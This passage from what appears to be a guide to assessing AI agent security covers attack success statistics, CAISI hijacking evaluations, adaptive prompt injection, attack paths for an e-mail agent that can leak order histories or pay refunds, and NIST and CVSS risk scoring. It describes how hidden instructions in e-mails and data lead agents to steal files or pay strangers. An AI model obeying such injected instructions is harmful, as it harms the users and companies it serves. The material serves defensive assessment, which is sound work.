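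An attacker can usually try more than once. With k independent attempts at the same rate p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the agent's true attack success rate were 2.95 per cent, the highest rate that 100 trials without a successful attack leave open, a stranger who sent 50 e-mails would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes in 100 attempts is therefore far too small to reassure an owner whose inbox receives thousands of messages a week.

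Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect of repetition without any jailbreak by giving Llama 2, an older and fairly small model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one response per request, none passed the keyword check or the stricter language-model judge. With 100 responses per request, all 50 passed the keyword check and 25 passed the stricter judge. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the true number of harmful answers may be lower.

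A judge's mistakes build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly counts 1 in 100 harmless responses as a successful attack, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of counting at least one success among 100 harmless responses. An assessor who reports success "within 100 attempts" should therefore read the responses that the judge counted as successes.

### When trials are not independent

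These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Attack tests often break both assumptions.

If six of the 400 runs in the test of the e-mail agent end in a refund, the pooled rate is 1.5 per cent. But if all six refunds came from the same e-mail, that e-mail worked in 6 of its 10 runs and the other 39 e-mails never worked. A stranger who comes up with the successful e-mail has a 94 per cent chance of getting a refund within three tries, assuming its true success rate is 60 per cent. The chance calculated from the pooled rate would be about 4 per cent.

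The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found the same unevenness in an evaluation. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The agent worked in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The testers hid instructions in data it would read and tried to make it carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless e-mail to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom.

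The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt at each attack and 80 per cent with 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. The average reached only 80 per cent because some attacks worked readily and others hardly ever did. CAISI recommends looking at the rate for each task as well as the average, partly because of this variation and partly because the tasks differ so much in the harm they do. A low rate for stealing files can matter more than a high rate for sending a harmless e-mail.

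Trials also overlap when the attacks are variants of one idea. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same attack repeated. (A red team is a group that attacks a system to test it.) One hundred rewordings of a fake message from the administrator test little beyond the agent's response to such messages. If all 100 attacks fail, the 3 per cent bound applies at most to attacks of that sort.

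The competition data have this problem despite their size. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but one participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers also note that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. They report a success rate of 4.82 per cent for agents that use tools, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. That narrow an interval is valid only if the attempts were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

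Earlier attempts can also change later ones. An agent may remember a previous message, or a mail system may block a sender after several suspicious ones. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* avoided this carry-over by running each attack 50 times, each time in a new environment. Using new environments makes the trials easier to interpret but leaves out attacks that build up over several messages. If the settings make a model give the same answer to the same input every time, ten identical runs count as one trial.

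For the e-mail agent, the assessor can group the test e-mails by the idea behind them and report successes for each group. "Six of 10 runs with one e-mail, none of 390 with the others" is far more useful than "1.5 per cent" because it shows that all the successes came from one e-mail.

### Attacks that adapt

Another part of CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested new attacks instead of repeating existing ones. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in the simulated office, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings. The 11 per cent figure correctly measured how the model handled known attacks, but it was a poor guide to what a capable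 attacker could do.

The model in that evaluation is now two years old, but fixed tests still miss many attacks that could succeed. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection against current agents on 1,024 tasks, and between 0.49 and 4.00 per cent succeeded, depending on the agent. They then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts, and the success rate rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent.

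Some of that rise could come from the extra attempts alone. By the formula above, 64 independent attempts with a 4 per cent chance of success each would succeed at least once 93 per cent of the time. With a 0.49 per cent chance each, the figure is 27 per cent. But an injection that has failed once on a task will often fail again, so repetition alone would probably succeed less often than this. The two ranges alone don't show how much the revisions contributed.

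They do show that an assessor can't use a rate measured with fixed attacks as an estimate of the rate a persistent attacker would achieve. For the e-mail agent, the higher range may be too pessimistic, because Chen and colleagues' attacker could study the agent's actions after each failure, while a stranger sees only the reply. A dishonest employee who can read the agent's logs would be more like the attacker in the test. The assessor can check which case applies in the entry for the attacker's access.

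Results also go out of date because attacks and models both change. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. An assessor who cites a success rate from an earlier round should check that the system still uses the model tested in that round.

### The criticism of benchmarks

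A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a machine learning security group, argues that benchmarks can't measure whether an AI system is secure. The report objects that publishing a benchmark contaminates it, because the tasks can end up in developers' training data, and that benchmarks measure narrow performance, whereas security emerges from a whole system. The security writer Bruce Schneier called it a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

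BIML compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and one well-known type of programming error. The industry later began analysing code and design, and then judging the processes companies use to build software. BIML expects AI security to follow a similar course and recommends managing risk through good assurance processes in the meantime.

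As support, BIML cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. This shows that a scoring program can credit work that nobody did, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a high score. It bears less directly on attack tests, because a tester who has found the refund in the payment record doesn't depend on such a program.

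In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks were meant to measure, their tasks and their scoring, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine the claims people draw from the scores. "Safety" and "robustness" are among the harder things to measure because a benchmark's designers must first decide what the words mean.

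An imperfect test can still expose a specific weakness. Nguyen and colleagues criticize success rates but accept that a single successful example demonstrates a vulnerability, though it doesn't show how consistently the attack works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also defends comparing models. Participants hijacked all 13 models at least once, but success rates differed sharply between models, which is useful to a company choosing between them.

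The reply is sound for individual weaknesses, and it doesn't really conflict with BIML's argument, which is against the idea of a meter that certifies a system as secure. If the e-mail agent pays the tester one refund, the test has shown that version 14 can be made to pay refunds to strangers under the test conditions, however badly the tester chose the other 39 e-mails. If it pays none, the quality of the whole set matters, because an attack nobody tried might still work. Comparing models can help a company choose one, but a ranking of models doesn't measure the security of an agent built on one of them.

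A successful attack may also be hard to repeat. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the more resistant Claude and GPT models. If a system owner tries the tester's e-mail once and the agent refuses, that doesn't disprove the result. The owner may have a better objection if the tester put the e-mail straight into the test copy, because a stranger's message would first have to get through the company's mail gateway.

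## Checking whether a weakness can be exploited here

To judge whether an attacker could exploit a weakness in this system, the assessor writes down the whole attack, from the attacker's first message to the harm, and lists what must be true at each step. The assessor then looks for evidence of each step and tests whether any safeguard blocks the attack.

### Writing down the attack

The written description of the attack has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. "Prompt injection could compromise the agent" is too vague to test, so the assessor could instead write "A stranger e-mails a complaint that contains an instruction, and version 14 sends the stranger another customer's order history."

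| What must be true | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway delivers the message | Test e-mail from an outside account, and the gateway's log | Delivered |
| The prompt attack filter lets the text through | The filter's log for the same message | Passed |
| The model follows the instruction | Record of tool calls | Asked for the other customer's orders in 4 of 10 runs |
| The agent's database account can read those orders | A query under that account in the test copy | Can read the whole customer table |
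| The mail tool sends the history without anyone's approval | Message in the stranger's test mailbox | Unknown: the test copy can't send mail outside the company |

The assessor has confirmed four of the steps but not the remaining one, so they can't yet report a leak or rule one out. Connecting the test copy to one outside mailbox would show whether the remaining step works.

The evidence has to come from the system itself. FedRAMP (2026), the programme through which US federal agencies approve cloud services, does not accept generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state. An assessor can ask a model to search the logs, but has to use the log entry as evidence rather than the model's summary of it.

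The first step should check whether an attacker's data can reach the agent through other systems, as well as whether the agent's server has an internet connection. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) distinguishes between systems that are accessible from the internet and those that are only reachable from it, because hostile data can pass through one system to another. Its example is a database on a private network that receives a harmful command through a public website. The e-mail agent could run on a server with no route to the internet and still read a stranger's instructions, because the mail system brings them in.

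Reaching the weak component is also only part of an attack. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, collected 75 cases in which a software project used a component with a known vulnerability, and had experts judge whether the vulnerability affected the project. For the 30 cases involving Go projects, they ran a scanner that checks whether the project's code can call the vulnerable function. The scanner flagged 21 cases, of which only 6 were affected, and missed one affected case. A program may be able to call a vulnerable function even though the conditions that trigger the flaw never arise.

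Most harms can happen in more than one way. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) draws the attacks on an LLM-based healthcare system as a tree, using AND to join steps the attacker needs together and OR to join alternatives. It assigns severity to the attacker's goal rather than to individual steps, so two goals can share the same route. With the e-mail agent, a leaked order history and a wrongful refund share every step up to the point where the model obeys the attacker.

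Blocking one AND step closes a path, but an attacker may still reach the goal by another. For example, a courier who types notes into the order system can get text to the model without going through the mail gateway. An assessor therefore needs only one complete path to show that an attack is possible, but has to check every path to show that it is impossible.

### When a safeguard counts

The stranger's instruction would still work if the owner of the e-mail agent encrypted the order histories at rest, which means that the disk holds them in scrambled form. This control could pass its configuration check, and it would protect the data from someone who stole the disk. But when the agent's account asks for an order, the database decrypts it and returns readable text, because the agent needs it to answer customers. The stranger's instruction makes the agent read the data in this ordinary way.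 Goldberg and Engelberg reason likewise about a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read, since whoever has permission to read it receives the decrypted files.

A compensating control is another safeguard that blocks or limits the specific way an attacker would exploit the weakness, so the assessor has to judge each safeguard separately for each attack. Encryption at rest is not a compensating control here because it does not block or limit the attack.

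| Safeguard | Sending an order history to a stranger | Paying a stranger a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | No effect | No effect |
| Mail tool that sends an order's details only to the address on that order | Blocks it | No effect |
| Cap of 50 euros per refund in the payment software | No effect | Limits each payment, but the stranger can ask again |
| Prompt attack filter at medium | Stops many injections and misses some | Stops many injections and misses some |
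| Sentence in the system prompt that forbids it | The model may disobey | The model may disobey |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a strict test for safeguards of this kind. It belongs to VEX, a format in which software makers state whether a known vulnerability affects their product. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists five reasons for answering "not affected":

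- The product doesn't contain the vulnerable component.
- It contains the component without the vulnerable code.
- The product never runs that code.
- An attacker can't control the code.
- A built-in protection prevents exploitation.

The last reason applies only if attackers cannot subvert the protection, users cannot configure or disable it, and it stops every known way of exploiting the flaw.

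The prompt attack filter fails this test because it lets some injections through and an administrator can weaken it. The address restriction might pass, but only if the agent can't edit the address on an order. If the agent has a tool for updating customer records, a stranger could have it change the address and then send the history. CISA leaves chains of attacks that involve future or unknown risks outside the scope of its five reasons. An assessor of agents can't ignore chains, since agents routinely combine tools.

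FedRAMP's rules are more lenient about filters. A provider may stop treating a weakness as reachable from the internet once something inspects and deflects the triggering data before the weak component processes it. That is reasonable when the filter can recognise everything that would trigger the flaw, but a filter that misses 30 of 200 injections, as in the earlier example, only makes exploitation less likely.

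FedRAMP's definitions help the assessor record such results accurately. A "partially mitigated" weakness is less likely to be exploited, or would do less harm if it were, but some risk of exploitation remains. A "fully mitigated" weakness still exists, but the likelihood or the impact of exploitation is negligible. A "false positive" was never present in an exploitable state. If the address restriction holds, the assessor records the weak filter as fully mitigated with respect to the leak and names the restriction. If the assessor recorded a false positive instead, someone might later relax the restriction without realising that it alone protected the order histories. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), providers should meet a set date for repairing any vulnerability that attackers are known to have exploited, even if they have fully mitigated it.

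### A study of 9,967 cloud alerts

In October 2026, Goldberg and Engelberg published measurements of how much this kind of checking changes. They first looked at the ratings that scanners assign. Each of 599 vendor rules gave one and the same severity every time it fired, over 99,073 failures. They then took 9,967 alerts with the severity HIGH, which two commercial platforms had raised in eight production environments, and had an AI agent rate each alert again. (They call the alerts "findings", as scanner makers do.)

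The alerts concerned cloud resources such as storage, servers and network rules, mostly on AWS. None of the results is specific to AI systems. The two researchers work for a security company, Sola Security. They built the agent themselves, according to *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026).

The agent works much like a human assessor. It states how an attacker would realistically exploit the failure, gathers evidence, revises the attack based on what it finds, and stops when it reaches a conclusion or uses up its budget. It can query the flagged resource's settings, trace what the resource connects to, and search data from other security products.

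One alert concerned a security group, a set of firewall rules that cloud customers attach to their machines. The group accepted traffic from any address on a port meant for administrators, and the vendor's rule rated this HIGH. The agent hypothesized that an attacker on the internet could reach a service behind the group. It found that the group protected only internal load balancers, which share out traffic among servers. Only someone already inside the network could reach a service through them, so the agent lowered the rating one level to MEDIUM.

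Overall, the agent lowered the ratings of 58.5 per cent of the alerts, raised 16.6 per cent and left 24.9 per cent unchanged. An unchanged rating doesn't necessarily mean that the agent confirmed it, because the agent also keeps the vendor's rating when its budget runs out or the evidence is too weak to justify a change.

Goldberg and Engelberg analysed in most detail the 4,772 changed ratings that depended on a fact they could look up through the cloud provider's interface. Of these, 19.9 per cent ended at CRITICAL, 66.0 per cent at MEDIUM, 11.6 per cent at LOW and 2.5 per cent at "informational", the lowest level. About four in five of the lowered alerts dropped only one level, to MEDIUM, and stayed in the queue.

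Six patterns account for these 4,772 verdicts. The table's last column lists comparable facts that an assessor of AI systems might look for. The study didn't test these.

| Pattern | Share | Usual effect | Comparable fact about an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resource is attached to nothing | 32.3% | Lowers | No application calls the alias with the weak guardrail |
| The internet can't reach it | 25.4% | Lowers | Only employees can put text in front of the model |
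| No live service runs behind it | 12.4% | Lowers | The company has switched the agent off |
| It admits only specific sources | 7.5% | Lowers | The agent reads messages from two named suppliers only |
| A block on the whole account neutralises the problem | 3.0% | Lowers | Company policy denies every AI account access to payments |
| The environment really does expose it to the public | 19.4% | Raises | A stranger's test e-mail produced a refund |

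Some of these facts are unreliable, since a company can switch an agent back on in a minute and an attacker may be able to forge a supplier's address. In one of the study's cases, a service with a vulnerable software package was running no tasks, but the study's agent lowered the alert by only one level because someone could start the service again. In another environment, where the service was running and used the package, the agent raised an alert from the same rule to CRITICAL.

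For 62 of the 138 rules, the agent raised the severity of some alerts and lowered the severity of others, and for 57 of those 62 it did both within a single environment. Giving each rule a better fixed severity therefore can't solve the problem, because the right rating differs between resources.

The deciding evidence came from connected resources for 29.8 per cent of the changed ratings and from another security product for 19.2 per cent. A tool that reads only the flagged resource would therefore have missed the deciding evidence for about 49 per cent of them. That share may be higher for an agent like the one that reads customers' mail, because its guardrail settings don't show what tools it has or who writes to it, but no one has measured this.

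Other evidence supports the finding that many alerts matter less than their rating suggests. In 53 of the 75 cases in *VEX-Bench*, experts judged that the vulnerability did not affect the project. FedRAMP likewise tells cloud providers that most traditional vulnerabilities that scanners detect are unlikely to be exploitable.

### What the live check confirmed

An agent that works from an outdated map of a company's systems could confidently reach false conclusions. Goldberg and Engelberg tested for this by going back to the cloud provider and rereading the facts that the agent's conclusions depended on, so that they weren't checking those conclusions against the same faulty data. For the security group, such a check would test whether the load balancers were still internal.

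Where the check gave a clear result, it confirmed 99.4 per cent of the deciding facts. All 24 contradictions came from three resources. Counting every undecided alert as wrong lowers the figure to 81.8 per cent, which the researchers give as a lower bound. They could run the check only in accounts where they had permission to read the data, and only one of the two platforms monitored those accounts. The check covered five types of resource.

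In the part of the study that the check covered, the stated facts were true at least 81.8 per cent of the time. The share of correct ratings could be lower, because a true fact can support a wrong rating. If an agent lowered the rating of the alert about the order histories because the database encrypts them at rest, a live check would confirm the encryption, but the rating would still be wrong. Goldberg and Engelberg also didn't measure how often their agent missed a fact that should have decided the case.

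The study left another 2,471 changed ratings unverified because the facts that decided them were recorded in other products and policies. Those ratings depended mainly on compensating controls and private network connections, and they are the judgements most like those an AI assessor makes.

Goldberg and Engelberg had no data on incidents either, so they can't show whether the agent's new ratings predict attacks better than the old ones. Their study is good evidence that context often changes a careful reader's judgement, and that the facts behind these judgements were mostly true where anyone could check them.

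### Evidence for lowering and raising a rating

Human assessors can also use the agent's evidence rules. A fact counts only if the agent has observed it and it bears on how the attack would work, so encryption at rest does not count in the cases above. If a manager says a firewall protects a service, the agent looks for the firewall in the data before it relies on the claim.

A query may return nothing because nobody collected the data, so an empty result doesn't prove that a system is safe. If a search of the e-mail agent's logs finds no injection attempts, the assessor has to check that the company was recording prompts during that period. If a safeguard could exist only in an application's code, which the assessing agent can't see, the agent neither raises nor lowers the rating because of it. A human assessor can often find out whether the safeguard exists by asking for the code.

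If the company has already accepted a risk, the agent treats that risk differently and takes it as stated. An assessor should keep risk acceptance out of the rating, because a leak is no less likely or harmful when a manager has decided to tolerate it.

The most debatable rule is that raising a rating takes more evidence than lowering it. The agent can lower a rating after observing one property that offsets the failure. To raise a rating, it needs positive evidence that the failure is worse in this environment, and it must also check that no firewall, list of permitted addresses or other plausible safeguard prevents exploitation.

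There is a reasonable case for this. Every alert in the study started at HIGH, so the vendor had already assumed the worst or close to it, and many such alerts turn out to matter less. Security staff have limited time, and a queue full of doubtful CRITICAL ratings would delay fixes for the weaknesses that really are critical. Most of the lowered alerts also fell by just one level, so they would still be fixed, only later.

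The first argument against is that a wrong decrease can do more harm than a wrong increase. A wrong increase wastes a few hours of work and may lead someone to disrupt a working system, while a wrong decrease leaves an exposure open and gives people little reason to look at it again. FedRAMP's recommended deadlines show how long the resulting delay can be. For a serious weakness in a service of FedRAMP's second-highest class, the provider has 4 days to reduce the risk if the weakness is reachable from the internet and likely to be exploitable, but 64 days if the provider judges the same weakness unlikely to be exploitable. When CISA announced its 2026 directive on security updates, it warned that AI may further shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and an attack.

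A simple calculation shows how sure an assessor needs to be. Let p be the probability that the exposure is real, R the cost of an unnecessary review, and L the cost of leaving a real exposure open. Lowering the rating is worthwhile only if

p × L < (1 − p) × R, which means p < R / (R + L)

If leaving an exposure open is 20 times as bad as doing a needless review, lowering the rating is justified only when p, the probability that the weakness can be exploited here, is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A single compensating property might make an assessor that confident, but often it won't. If lowering the rating only delays the review by a month, the loss L is smaller, so weaker evidence is enough.

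A single compensating property also blocks only the paths that run through it. Goldberg and Engelberg write that "showing a finding safe means ruling out every path to it", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that accepts one property. The rule makes wrong decreases more likely, but the study can't show how often wrong decreases happened because it didn't count missed facts.

*VEX-Bench* does give a count for a related task. Its AI agents had to decide whether a known vulnerability affected a software project, and Shi and colleagues ran each model three times on the 75 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally accurate, at 89.3 and 88.4 per cent, but they made different mistakes:

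| Average per run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected cases wrongly cleared, out of 22 | 6 | about 3 |
| Unaffected cases wrongly flagged, out of 53 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 produced fewer false alarms but missed about twice as many real problems. Developers have since released stronger models, so these error rates are probably out of date. The example still shows why anyone who lets a model lower ratings needs to know how often it wrongly clears a real problem. Overall accuracy can hide these errors, because a program that cleared every case would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

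Under FedRAMP's rules, providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence proves otherwise, and they should treat an unknown effect on customers as debilitating until they know better. These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. FedRAMP also warns that providers who routinely dismiss weaknesses without careful thought are more likely to be attacked through one of them.

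For an AI system that strangers can write to, the arguments against the study's rule seem stronger. A sensible alternative is to ask for more evidence the further a rating falls:

| Change | Evidence needed | In the e-mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by one level | A safeguard that the assessor has seen limit the written attack | The payment software refused a test refund above 50 euros |
| Lower to the bottom of the scale | A safeguard that blocks the attack, and a check of every other input and tool in the context record | The mail tool refused a stranger's address, the agent can't edit addresses, and no other tool sends data out |
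| Raise | One complete path to a harm that the original rating didn't take into account | A message from an outside account led to a refund |
| Leave unchanged | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The test copy can't send mail, so the last step stays unknown |

Goldberg and Engelberg require a search for safeguards before raising a rating. A complete test from outside already meets this requirement, because the message has passed every safeguard. If the assessor has only inferred the path from settings, they must still search for safeguards separately. The assessor also records what would reopen a lowered rating, such as a new tool or a change to the mail tool's restriction.

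### Keeping AI-made adjustments within bounds

Companies that receive thousands of alerts will want a model to do some of this work, and a model can misjudge a case or give different answers to the same question. In May 2026, Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, proposed to contain the damage by letting the AI adjust only the inputs to a score. The AI may change the severity of an alert, and a fixed formula then calculates the score of the resource:

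score from alerts = cap × (1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…)

Each w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on an alert's severity. Further alerts raise the score by less and less, and the score never exceeds the cap. The standard weights are 0.08 for MEDIUM, 0.35 for HIGH and 0.70 for CRITICAL. With the cap of 0.75 from the researchers' example, a resource with one HIGH alert scores 0.26. The score falls to 0.06 if the AI lowers the alert to MEDIUM and rises to 0.53 if the AI raises it to CRITICAL.

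Engelberg and colleagues tried this on data from one organisation with 131,625 resources, again mostly on AWS. Among the resources for which the AI had changed at least one severity, the share in the lowest band, INFO, rose from zero to 53 per cent with the standard weights, while the share in LOW fell from 84 to 35 per cent. None of these resources ended in the HIGH or CRITICAL band under any of the six sets of weights they tried. They conclude that the AI's adjustments refine the lower part of the ranking without creating extreme scores.

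The arithmetic may explain much of that result. The HIGH band starts at 0.8, so with a cap of 0.75 no number of alerts could move a resource into it, whatever the AI did. The experiment shows that the formula limits the effect of the AI's mistakes, but not that the AI's judgements were good. Engelberg and colleagues, too, had no incident data to test those judgements against.

The cap also limits correct increases. To exceed it, a resource needs either a high rating for its importance to the business or an attack path that the system has recognised, which counts towards a separate, uncapped score. Only 8 of the 39,304 resources with any sign of risk had a recognised attack path. The separate score is 1 − e^(−p/τ), where p is the number of paths and τ sets how quickly the score rises. In the researchers' worked example, τ is 0.6 and one path scores 0.81. In their experiments, the standard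 value of τ is 7, so one path scores only 0.13, half as much as a single HIGH alert, and a resource would need 12 paths to reach the HIGH band. For the e-mail agent, one working path from a stranger's message to a refund is enough to cause the harm.

The agent in the October study also worked within limits. It could raise an alert by at most one level but lower it by up to three, from HIGH to informational. A company that wants a model to re-rate alerts about its AI systems could reverse those limits. The model could lower a rating by one level on its own, and a person would have to approve any further reduction. An attack that a tester has reproduced from start to finish would override any cap.

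## Combining likelihood and impact into a rating

The assessor of the e-mail agent has now shown that a stranger's message can lead to a refund. The system owner can use a rating to compare the seriousness of this problem with that of the others on the list. Several published methods can rate the same weakness anywhere from "very low" to "critical", mostly because they start from different facts.

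### NIST's likelihood and impact tables

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually called *Special Publication 800-30*, rates risk with lookup tables. Its scales have five levels, and organisations may adapt them.

The assessor chooses a period, such as the next six months, and judges how likely it is that someone will start the attack in that time. This depends on the attackers' capability, intent and choice of targets. The assessor then judges how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has started. A table combines the two judgements into an overall likelihood:

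| Likelihood that the attack starts | Harm follows: very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

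Another table combines that result with the impact. The impact levels resemble the three in FIPS 199, with one added at each end.

| Overall likelihood | Impact: very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
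| Very low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The e-mail agent has a public address and can pay out money, so the assessor might rate the likelihood of an attempt as high. The impact is also high, because refunds have no cap and the company could suffer a major financial loss.

The chance of success depends on what the assessor counts as one attack. In the earlier test, 6 of 400 runs led to a refund, so a single hostile e-mail has a "low" chance of success, which gives a moderate overall likelihood and a moderate risk. An attacker who sends fifty different e-mails and repeats whichever one works is far more likely to succeed, and a "high" chance of success gives a high risk. Attackers can usually keep trying, so the persistent attacker is the better basis for the rating. The assessor should record beside the rating what was counted as one attack.

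NIST also has assessors list predisposing conditions, which are features of an organisation or system that affect how likely an attack is to cause harm. Some concern information, such as a duty to protect personal data. Others are technical, such as whether the system is connected to a network and whether its functions are restricted. Operational ones include how many people have access and how carefully the organisation vets them. NIST gives the example of an organisation without a database system, which isn't at risk from attacks that inject database commands.

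Most predisposing conditions are facts already in the context record, such as who can write to the system. NIST adds a scale for how widely each condition applies across the organisation. For example, if a company connects all its agents to public inboxes, an injection that works on one may work on many.

NIST's method can count harm twice. Its scale for the severity of a vulnerability includes the harm the vulnerability could cause. The guide suggests using that severity to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and the final table then counts the harm again. An assessor can avoid this by judging the chance of success only from exposure, ease of attack and safeguards.

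In the final table, the risk is never higher than the impact. The canteen chatbot's risk is therefore very low even if employees get past its filter every day. But a "low" rating can describe both a very likely event with limited effects and a very unlikely event with catastrophic effects. NIST describes a low risk as one whose effects would be limited, which is misleading in the second case. The report should therefore give the likelihood and the impact beside the combined rating.

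For risks with similar ratings, NIST suggests considering whether the harm would come now or later, what the total loss would be if the event recurred, and whether one event would make others more likely. A cap of 50 euros per refund, for example, looks less reassuring if a stranger can collect 50 euros every day.

### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

A common shortcut is to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does this for AI systems. A likelihood of 1 means an attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, while 5 means automated tools make it easy. Impact runs from a negligible loss of quality to catastrophic outcomes such as a leak of personal data. A product of up to 5 is low, 6 to 11 is medium, 12 to 19 is high, and 20 or more is critical.

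A very difficult attack that exposes every customer's data scores 1 × 5 = 5, and an easy attack that makes replies slightly worse scores 5 × 1 = 5. Both are rated "low", but they call for different decisions. For the possible leak, the owner might limit how much data the agent can read and prepare an incident plan. Fixing the replies could wait until a developer has time.

The products tie because ranks give only an order, without saying how far apart the levels are. Suppose a company's levels correspond to these values:

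| Rank | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | €100 |
| 3 | 10% | €10,000 |
| 5 | 90% | €10 million |

The unlikely leak then has an expected loss of €10,000 a year, and the frequent nuisance has one of €90. A problem with rank 3 on both scales scores 9 and is rated "medium", although its expected loss is only €1,000 a year. Multiplying the ranks therefore puts it above the leak, which has ten times the expected loss. Expected loss doesn't settle the decision either, since a company that can easily absorb €1,000 every year may not survive losing €10 million once.

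*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plain product of likelihood and impact with an exponential, risk-averse function, then adjusts the result for factors such as context and technical exposure. This can give severe harms more weight, but someone still has to justify the function's shape.

The case study in *STRIDE-AI* shows how hard it is to choose the ranks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran 50 hostile prompts three times each against a chatbot that read customers' e-mails. About 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers rated the risk 4 × 5 = 20, or critical. However, the caption of their scoring matrix reserves "critical" for scores above 20, which would make this risk only high. After they added defences, the success rate fell to 15 per cent and the rating to 2 × 5 = 10, or medium.

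A likelihood of 2 is hard to defend if strangers can write to the chatbot. If each attempt independently has a 15 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The likelihood scale is based on the tools and skill an attack needs, so it doesn't specify a rank for a 15 per cent success rate.

### CVSS version 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security incident teams, maintains it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides the inputs, or metrics, into four groups:

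- **Base metrics** describe the vulnerability itself. They include where the attacker must be, which defences and circumstances stand in the way, which privileges the attack needs and whether a user must do something. They also grade the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in others.
- **Threat metrics** record whether attackers have a working exploit or already use one.
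- **Environmental metrics** replace base values with values that are true in a particular environment, and record how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter there.
- **Supplemental metrics** add information without changing the score.

Suppliers usually provide the base metrics and assume a reasonable worst case. Only the organisation that uses the product can provide the environmental metrics. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, supplies base assessments only, so a company that copies a score from it has a rating for the product rather than for its own system. FIRST asks people to label scores by the metrics they use, with CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BE for base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE for base, threat and environmental metrics.

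Suppose the e-mail agent and the canteen chatbot run on the same agent framework, the software that passes a model's requests to its tools. The supplier announces a flaw in the framework. If a message contains a command in a certain format, the framework runs the command without first sending it to the model. The table treats each AI system and its tools as one system.

| Metric | Supplier's base value | E-mail agent | Canteen chatbot |
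|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's location | Anywhere on the network | Unchanged | Unchanged, because employees use it from their phones |
| Privileges needed | None | Unchanged, because anyone can send mail | Low: an employee account |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | Unchanged: the whole customer table | None: the menu isn't secret |
| Loss of integrity | High | Unchanged: refunds without a cap | Low: a false reply |
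| Loss of availability | High | Unchanged, because nobody has tested it | None: the only tool reads the menu |
| **Score** | **9.3, critical** | **9.3, critical** | **5.3, medium** |

The remaining metrics keep the supplier's values, which describe a simple attack that needs no action by a user and doesn't harm other systems. The need for an employee account alone would lower the chatbot's score only to 8.7. The rest of the drop comes from how little harm the chatbot can do.

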